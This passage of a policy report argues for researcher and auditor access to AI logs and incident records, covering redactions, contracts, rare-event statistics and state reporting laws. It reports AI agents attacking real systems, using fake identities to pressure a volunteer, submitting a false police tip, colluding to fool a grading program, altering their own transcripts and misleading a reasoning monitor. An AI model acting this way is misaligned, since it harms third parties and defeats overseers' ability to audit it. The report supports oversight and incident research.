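A log may contain the exact wording that persuaded a model to help with something it should have refused. Publishing it would be like publishing an unrepaired weakness in a network. Someone can also work out where a model's limits are by comparing thousands of refused and accepted requests. Hurel and colleagues list both final replies and patterns of refusal among the data that could help people bypass safeguards or copy a model. Google supported their work, and they acknowledge that some of the threats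 they describe are hypothetical.

Researchers can sometimes measure this problem without new methods of attack. Nicholas reports that when people tried a publicly available jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safeguards) on WildChat's models, it worked 70% of the time. That figure is useful to safety researchers but gives attackers almost nothing they couldn't already find online.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its 2026 pilot. It shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards, rather than what they were trying to do. The figures cover only the clusters of open-ended answers.

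| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations they covered | Size compared with the average cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% | 2.3 times |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% | 1.2 times |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% | 1.6 times |

The last column divides the share of conversations by the share of clusters. Stanford received 891 clusters, so 1.9% is about 17 clusters. The Oxford figure excludes the question whose results Anthropic deleted entirely. Anthropic also checked for privacy and quality problems during the same review, so it may have removed some of the clusters for those reasons.

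These figures are strong evidence against refusing all access in order to protect safeguards, since more than 95% of the conversations in each study were in clusters that Anthropic released unchanged. But the affected clusters were larger than average, and they are the ones that a researcher studying how safeguards fail would want. Losing 17 clusters might matter more to that researcher than receiving all the others.

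Anthropic also made all of these decisions itself. Its Societal Impacts team, which ran the pilot and wanted it to produce independent research, had the final say. The team gave its partners a brief reason for each redaction, but they couldn't compare the reason with the original text. An independent security expert could read the redacted clusters under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the reasons were sound. The company could also release the missing descriptions once it had fixed the weakness, as software makers often do.

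Raw transcripts would be harder to make safe than descriptions, because the method of attack is often the user's own words, and removing them may leave a researcher unable to tell why the safeguard failed. A contract can delay publication and forbid researchers to pass the method on. Such a contract is enough for a small group of security specialists, but it is hard to enforce with hundreds of applicants.

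### When one company builds on another's model

In the invoicing example, the model's developer has the manager's prompt but may not have the right to share it. The developer has made promises to the software company that sells the agent, and the software company has made promises to the building firm. A researcher who persuades only the developer may still need permission from the other two.

Business customers insist on such promises partly because they are wary of the developer. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, warn that AI developers could learn their customers' expertise from prompts and then compete with them. Developers say they don't train models on business customers' data, but Dinneen and Vagle argue that they have strong incentives to change or evade that policy. This is a prediction, not a report of something that has happened. Even so,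 giving these prompts to a university would make a developer's customers more suspicious.

Sometimes a company has no data to share. Nicholas found in 2024 that many chatbot companies offered certain business customers a zero-retention option, meaning the company doesn't keep the customer's data.

These obligations probably explain why Anthropic left Team, Enterprise and API customers out of its pilot. In its threat model, the company treats the exposure of an organisation's private activities as an issue of commercial confidentiality rather than personal privacy. Nicholas, who argues for more access, also left business services out of the 2024 report because of trade secrets. Research samples can still contain business secrets, because employees also paste source code and confidential documents into consumer chatbots.

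Customers' secrets are a legitimate concern, but the contract that prevents sharing in this case could be rewritten to help permit it. A developer could offer business customers a clause that allows research on their logs, perhaps in return for a lower price. The software company could ask the building firm for the same permission. Researchers would then receive only totals combined across many firms, such as how often agents sent payment demands without approval.

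Anthropic's tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, but one large firm may have 500 accounts, so a cluster could pass and still describe a single firm. Totals from business data should therefore also require a minimum number of organisations. The sample would also be skewed, because firms whose agents had caused trouble would be the most likely to decline to take part.

### Strategy, lawsuits and embarrassment

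Publishing only totals doesn't remove the concern about business plans, because the totals themselves would interest a competitor. If a table shows that legal questions to a chatbot have doubled in six months, a rival may decide to build a product for lawyers. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already publish detailed reports about what people do with their chatbots, so they can't regard all such information as secret. The sensitive information is mainly absolute numbers of users and anything about unreleased features. A company can protect these by publishing percentages, delaying the results by a few months and keeping a contractual right to remove confidential information, as Anthropic did in its pilot.

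Aggregation and ordinary contracts would not protect a company from bad publicity. A finding that a chatbot often encouraged people to stop taking their medicine would make news however well the researchers protected everyone's privacy. It could also support lawsuits and lower the company's share price. Only a veto over publication would prevent this, and a company with a veto could suppress the findings that matter most to the public.

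Lawyers have a legitimate reason for caution, because a study may be wrong and a headline based on a badly worded question can do damage before anyone corrects it. The company should therefore have time to point out errors before publication. But if the finding is accurate, the company's only remaining reason to object is to avoid embarrassment and liability.

Lawmakers have already rejected companies' wish to hide embarrassing information about network security. They passed data breach laws because many companies would otherwise keep quiet. Moore and colleagues note that organisations weigh the cost of obeying these laws against the effect of disclosure on their sales and share price. Anthropic also accepts, at least for its own pilot, that embarrassment does not justify secrecy. In its threat model, it treats an unflattering pattern, such as many users asking for advice on cheating on their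 partners, as a research result and not a privacy harm.

A company that withholds data because it fears embarrassment is unlikely to say so. Moore and colleagues suspect that some organisations use uncertain legal liability as "a foil for other motivations not to share". When Facebook shut down New York University's study of political advertisements, it said that a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to do so. The Commission replied that the agreement did not require this, and rebuked Facebook for using it "as a pretext to advance other aims", according to Nicholas.

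Researchers can test whether a company's objection is sincere by offering a version of the study that removes the stated danger. If a developer objects to sharing transcripts because of distillation, researchers can ask for counts instead, and the developer would need a different reason to refuse those.

### Antitrust law and research access

Companies also cite antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that harm customers, as a reason not to pool data. Two AI developers that exchanged logs might learn about each other's customers and plans. Moore and colleagues reply that this worry arose from companies sharing data with one another for day-to-day defence, not with researchers. They argue that research access could even reduce antitrust concerns, because the knowledge gained would benefit consumers and narrow the gap between companies that have data and those that don't.

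The argument is plausible, but Moore and colleagues cite no case in which a court or regulator accepted it. Its strength also depends on who gets access. Public results would help a small AI company as much as a large one, but private results shared with only a few favoured partners could strengthen the developer's position. A repository of several developers' logs would also need rules to stop each developer from reading its rivals' data.

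The US agencies' advisory urges model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare signs of distillation with each other, since a rival may spread its requests across many services. If companies can find a lawful way to do that, antitrust law is a weak reason for refusing to share data with a university.

### Whether technology leaves companies without an excuse

Beers and Toner argue that AI companies "can no longer use privacy, security, and IP as conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. They base this on the two trials of OpenMined's software for remote analysis.

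In the first, the video site Dailymotion ran outside researchers' code on data about its recommendations. The researchers found that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Beers and Toner say this arrangement avoided the need for extensive legal review.

The second trial tested whether Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute could evaluate a model while each kept its own material secret. The model and the Institute's biology questions went into a secure enclave, which produced certificates proving it had run only the code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, an old one, and both it and the questions were already public, so neither side risked a real secret. Beers and Toner say using the method on the largest models will take significant engineering work.

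Their claim is a convincing reply to a company that refuses all access because outsiders would see its raw data. It is weaker when the results themselves are sensitive. An enclave can hide every transcript and still produce a table that reveals a company's plans or describes a way around its safeguards, so someone has to check the output.

The technology also doesn't make an unwilling company cooperate. In every case so far, the owner could refuse any question. Dailymotion's result was favourable to the company, and the case doesn't show how it would have responded to a more threatening question. Beers and Toner recognise this problem and want laws that require companies to allow important research they would rather decline. The trade-secret exception in Europe's Article 40 would then be easier to apply, because a regulator could order an analysis without requiring the company to hand over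 its data.

### What companies could get in return

According to Moore and colleagues, the risks of sharing are direct and easy to foresee, while the benefits are uncertain and often go to somebody else. A cautious manager will therefore refuse even if sharing would do more good than harm overall. PREDICT and IMPACT reduced this imbalance by giving providers several things in return.

| What PREDICT and IMPACT offered | What might do the same for an AI developer |
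|---|---|
| Funding to collect and prepare data | Expert research that the developer can't easily do itself |
| Control over the terms, and data that stayed with the provider | Analysis on the developer's own machines |
| Limits on liability | Legal protection for sharing in good faith |
| Standard contracts | The same terms for every large developer |

Working with outside researchers can give a developer skills it lacks, which is partly why Anthropic chose its partners. Outside research can also be worth more to a developer than its own reports, because customers and regulators have less reason to doubt it. This second benefit depends on the researchers being free to publish unfavorable findings.

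Nicholas wants lawmakers to assure AI companies that they won't be accused of violating privacy for supporting well-designed research. A law could protect developers from being sued for sharing data if they followed an approved procedure. It shouldn't protect them from claims about harm that the research uncovers, or companies could use research access to escape responsibility for their products.

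Standard terms would also make embarrassing disclosures less damaging. When only one developer opens its logs, its chatbot's failures will be in the news while its competitors' remain hidden. If five developers open their logs on the same terms, each company's failures will appear beside the others', and the company with the best record can advertise it.

Developers that contributed incident records to a shared collection might also be rewarded with warnings about new attacks on other companies. In network security, however, organisations often prefer to receive such information without supplying any. Moore and colleagues reported in 2019 that only six organisations outside the federal government were sharing data through a Department of Homeland Security programme for exchanging signs of attack. A collection of AI incidents would probably need to restrict its warnings to companies that contributed.

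If large developers still decide that sharing isn't worth the risk, governments can make access a condition of something the companies want. The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of drugs and medical devices to share clinical trial data with researchers, and Nicholas says it has done so without major risks to patients' privacy. AI developers generally don't need a regulator's approval to sell a chatbot, but many want government contracts, and a public agency could refuse to buy an AI system unless independent researchers could query its logs.

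## Whether summaries are enough to study incidents and rare misbehaviour

With query access, researchers could count misdirected payment demands, such as the one that reached Dana Reyes's employer instead of her. But they wouldn't know whether the customer record was wrong, the agent misread it, or the agent detected the error and sent the demand anyway. To find out, someone has to read the log entry and everything that led up to it.

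Supporters of summaries reply that most research doesn't need full records. The Stanford team in Anthropic's pilot learned a good deal from tables alone about how people work with Claude. Supporters of full records answer that safety researchers mainly study failures, and that a summary may leave out a rare failure or include it without explaining it.

### A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

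If a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking prescribed medicine once in every 100,000 conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 100 such cases a day. A random sample of 250,000 conversations, roughly what each team in Anthropic's pilot received, would contain 2.5 cases on average.

The number varies from sample to sample. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of finding exactly k cases:

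P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!,

where λ is the average, here 2.5.

| Cases in the sample | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| 1 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 25.7% |
| 3 to 9 | 45.6% |
| 10 or more | 0.03% |

About one team in 12 would therefore have no cases in its sample. The others would probably not see their cases either, because query tools drop small groups to protect privacy. If the minimum group size were ten conversations, only about one sample in 3,600 would contain enough cases for the behaviour to form its own group.

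If a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 300,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case, but a 95% chance of at least ten requires about 1.57 million. If a team finds no cases in 250,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 in 100,000, at the 95% confidence level.

A fixed-choice question avoids the need to form a group, but false alarms can far outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the model that answers the question reports the behaviour by mistake in only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That would produce 250 false alarms in the sample, alongside two or three real cases, so the table would overstate how often the behaviour occurs about a hundredfold.

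### Searching for likely cases

A company can search all its logs and let reviewers read only the likely cases. In a hypothetical example, 100 million conversations contain 1,000 real cases.

| Stage | Conversations left | Real cases among them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 100,000,000 | 1,000 |
| After a cheap filter that keeps 80% of real cases and 0.1% of the rest | About 100,800 | 800 |
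| After a slower model that keeps 90% of real cases and 1% of the rest | About 1,720 | 720 |

A small team could read 1,720 flagged conversations, discard the false alarms and study 720 real failures. Far fewer people would lose privacy than if the team read a random sample of 250,000 conversations, although the flagged ones would be among the most sensitive and some of the people who wrote them would be identifiable.

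The filters would miss 280 cases, probably the least typical ones. Reviewers could look for these by also reading some unflagged conversations, but this works poorly for rare events. If they read 1,000 and found nothing, the rate among unflagged conversations could still be 0.3%, or about 300,000 cases. Reviewing flagged cases is a good way to find and explain examples, but it doesn't reliably measure how often something happens.

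Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026 for cybersecurity tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts (the full records of an agent's reasoning and actions) and found three incidents, which the company announced on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff realised that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

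Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access kept 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The incidents involved seven runs, so a random sample of 250,000 transcripts would have had about a 1 in 275 chance of including any of them.

Outsiders can't check how well Claude reviewed the 9.2 million. But the fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing records for an outside investigator, so an audit can be useful even before the auditor reads them.

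### How security incident data reach operators

The well-established channels for sharing network security incident data mainly serve the people who defend networks. Companies in the same industry use information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) to exchange warnings, with details such as the addresses that attackers use and the hashes of malicious files. Moore and colleagues cite membership prices of $10,000 to $100,000 for such groups.

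Some cheaper channels give details of threats to the people who can act on them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, scans the internet and sends network owners free reports about infected or exposed machines on their networks. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, runs an exchange where members share reports of fraudulent e-mails and websites, and it regularly publishes totals for everyone else.

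In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack for a cybersecurity purpose, as long as they first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Congress let the Act lapse in the autumn of 2025, revived it that November, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Protection after that date depends on another renewal, so a company can't safely plan a multi-year research programme around it.

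Researchers get less data than operators do, partly for legal reasons. Moore and colleagues found few laws that encourage sharing by reducing liability, and even those do not focus on research. The benefits of research also come more slowly and are harder to measure. An operator can block a malicious address the same day, while a study of how attackers change their methods may take years to be useful. Moore and colleagues compare the preference for operators to a health budget that pays for emergency rooms and neglects prevention.

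Network operators need less context than researchers do. An operator can block an address without knowing how the attack unfolded, but a researcher who wants to explain the attack needs the case file, which companies guard most closely. Similarly, an AI developer can use a short warning to block a known method of misuse, but can't learn from it why an agent misbehaved.

### The July incident at the UK AI Security Institute

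The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests leading models. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

In ten of the runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

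AISI held the transcripts because it had run the tests, and GitHub, which hosted the project, had its own records of the fake accounts. AISI told GitHub and contacted affected people, then published its first report on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI also searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar conduct.

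On 23 October, 87 days after the discovery, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went beyond the permitted scope. The behaviour was therefore common in this exercise, and even a small sample of the runs would probably have included it.

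A count of the runs did not explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. For its technical report, AISI recreated the exercise and questioned the model (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. A summary that recorded only the model's stated reason would have led readers to conclude that Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake.

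XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. The models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. Outsiders can read both explanations, but to test them they would need to run the models in the same exercise, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation.

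### An explanation that changed

Anthropic's own four incidents are even better evidence that researchers need full records, because the company changed its explanation after studying them more closely. On 30 July, it said the incidents it had found were closer to operational failures than to faults in the model. The tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude had repeatedly called what it found there a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

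In the meantime, its researchers had rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence each time to see whether the model acted differently. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 wrote that it might cause harm but usually continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked much less often. A table of incidents might group both models together as agents that attacked a real system, although they would probably need different remedies.

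Anthropic also tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Models that summarise logs for researchers could make the same mistake. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces software for studying agents' transcripts, therefore advises reviewers to check automated judgments against the passages that support them.

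Anthropic published the complete Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident, so anyone can dispute Anthropic's interpretation, although only people with access to the model can repeat the reruns. Publication was easier because the transcript came from a test rather than a customer's conversation. Privacy is generally a much weaker objection to publishing test transcripts, though companies still need to remove passwords or personal data that an agent took from its victims.

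### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives outsiders much less to study. It describes four kinds of conduct: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits.

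Anthropic held the transcripts, and the website owners would have had records of the visits. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but the public report names none of the organisations. It also leaves out some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

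These are good reasons for caution, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic's judgment that the actions had minimal impact. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police, one of the affected organisations, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

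The remedies suggested for the pilot's redacted clusters would work here too: a confidential outside check, and publication after repairs. Anthropic could also publish the date each action took place, the date staff discovered it, and the date the website's owner heard about it.

### When agents work together or alter their records

Some failures involve many agents, so researchers can't understand them by reading each transcript separately. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

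A tool that summarised one transcript at a time might have reported that 700 agents had attacked the same site, Hugging Face. The messages between the agents showed that many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking together for a way to fool the program that would mark their work. They attacked the site while trying to learn how that program worked.

The investigators also used summaries. They sorted more than 70,000 messages and files by purpose and plotted them by the hour, which showed when the agents switched from other projects to the attack. But they also had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to help interpret the graphs.

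Even these transcripts were not fully reliable. The agents had learned to make a record show a different command from the one they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small alterations of this kind. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the agent couldn't change, such as network logs from a separate system. At AISI, the first sign of trouble was network traffic that the security team noticed before anyone read the agent's transcript.

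### What the state reporting laws require

In all these cases, the organisations decided how much to tell the public. Three US states have begun to require reports, but these go mostly to officials.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office will publish an annual summary of the reports in anonymized, aggregate form.

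New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to file a report. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will report to the state, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

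None of these laws gives outside researchers a right to the underlying logs. California's annual summary may be even less informative than a company's own reports, because it can be hard to describe a handful of incidents from a few developers without revealing who was involved.

The definitions also leave out many kinds of misbehaviour. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. One covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer and injured nobody, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report it. OpenAI's agents are a harder case because they tried to fool the developer's own scoring program.

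### A proposal for sharing AI incidents

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose dedicated, trusted systems for sharing incident reports, threat warnings and security lessons. They asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations to rank possible improvements in AI security. Incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI companies, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for an AI version of existing industry information-sharing centres.

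Several of the proposal's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems. They disclose that some of the proposal's recommendations, including red-teaming and audits, could bring the company business, but the disclosure does not mention incident sharing. Irregular also has direct experience of the problem. Anthropic did not name the partner that built the tests in its July incidents, but Forkast identified it as Irregular.

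The plan is for AI developers, the rest of industry and government to share information with one another. It does not include researchers, who were also an afterthought in network security. If the new system only passes on warnings, developers may learn to block a failure without anyone outside finding out why it happened. Its founders could avoid this by keeping the full incident files and setting rules for how researchers can apply for them once the immediate danger has passed.

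### A few auditors or many researchers

The best alternative to wide access is to give a few trusted auditors full access. After the Hugging Face attack, METR described what a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A company could hardly give hundreds of applicants this much access.

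METR's recent work shows how much the terms of access can vary.

| Investigation | What the investigators could use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Part of Anthropic's August risk report | The report itself | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, with Redwood Research | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, and answers from staff | Six days on site; a restricted scope; OpenAI could redact non-public information |
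| Anthropic's four incidents | Transcripts from before and after the incidents as well, and staff who may share confidential information | Eight weeks at first, with a possible extension |

Anthropic made no redactions in the review of its risk report, and the conclusions did not change (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But a review of a company's own report can mainly test the report's reasoning, not whether the company left out an incident. In October, Anthropic went further and gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems that employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

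OpenAI's inquiry also had important gaps. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They took no payment and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents in the United States, and suggested making this compulsory after serious incidents.

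Even an auditor with excellent access can't let everyone else check its work. METR also studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed commercially sensitive information from METR's report. The company refused a UK House of Commons committee's request for the full version. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded on Anthropic's behalf that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that day, 4 December, and asked for a confidential copy within a week. A second group of readers bound by confidentiality could tell the public whether any of the redacted material changes the conclusions.

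Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models, and that in May they had probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but described both incidents as near-misses. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the company's premises and a log of every file an auditor opens. They also warn that auditors who work for several developers may accidentally pass one company's secrets to another.

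When there are only a few auditors, it matters a great deal who they are. METR appears in most of these cases, and AISI planned to ask it for a review too. Even if METR's staff are excellent, they have limited time, share many assumptions, and depend on companies to invite them back. A regulator could appoint auditors from a larger pool and guarantee them enough time and the right to publish their conclusions.

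Wider access to summaries would still be necessary, because the auditors can't think of every question. A medical researcher might notice a pattern in health conversations that a cybersecurity specialist would overlook, and even a rough count could justify a closer look. The auditor could then read the relevant conversations, check that the problem was real and publish a description precise enough for other researchers to search for it in other companies' logs. With the invoicing agent, a researcher might spot an unusual number of complaints about misdirected demands, and an auditor might then read the full records of 50 of them to find out what went wrong.
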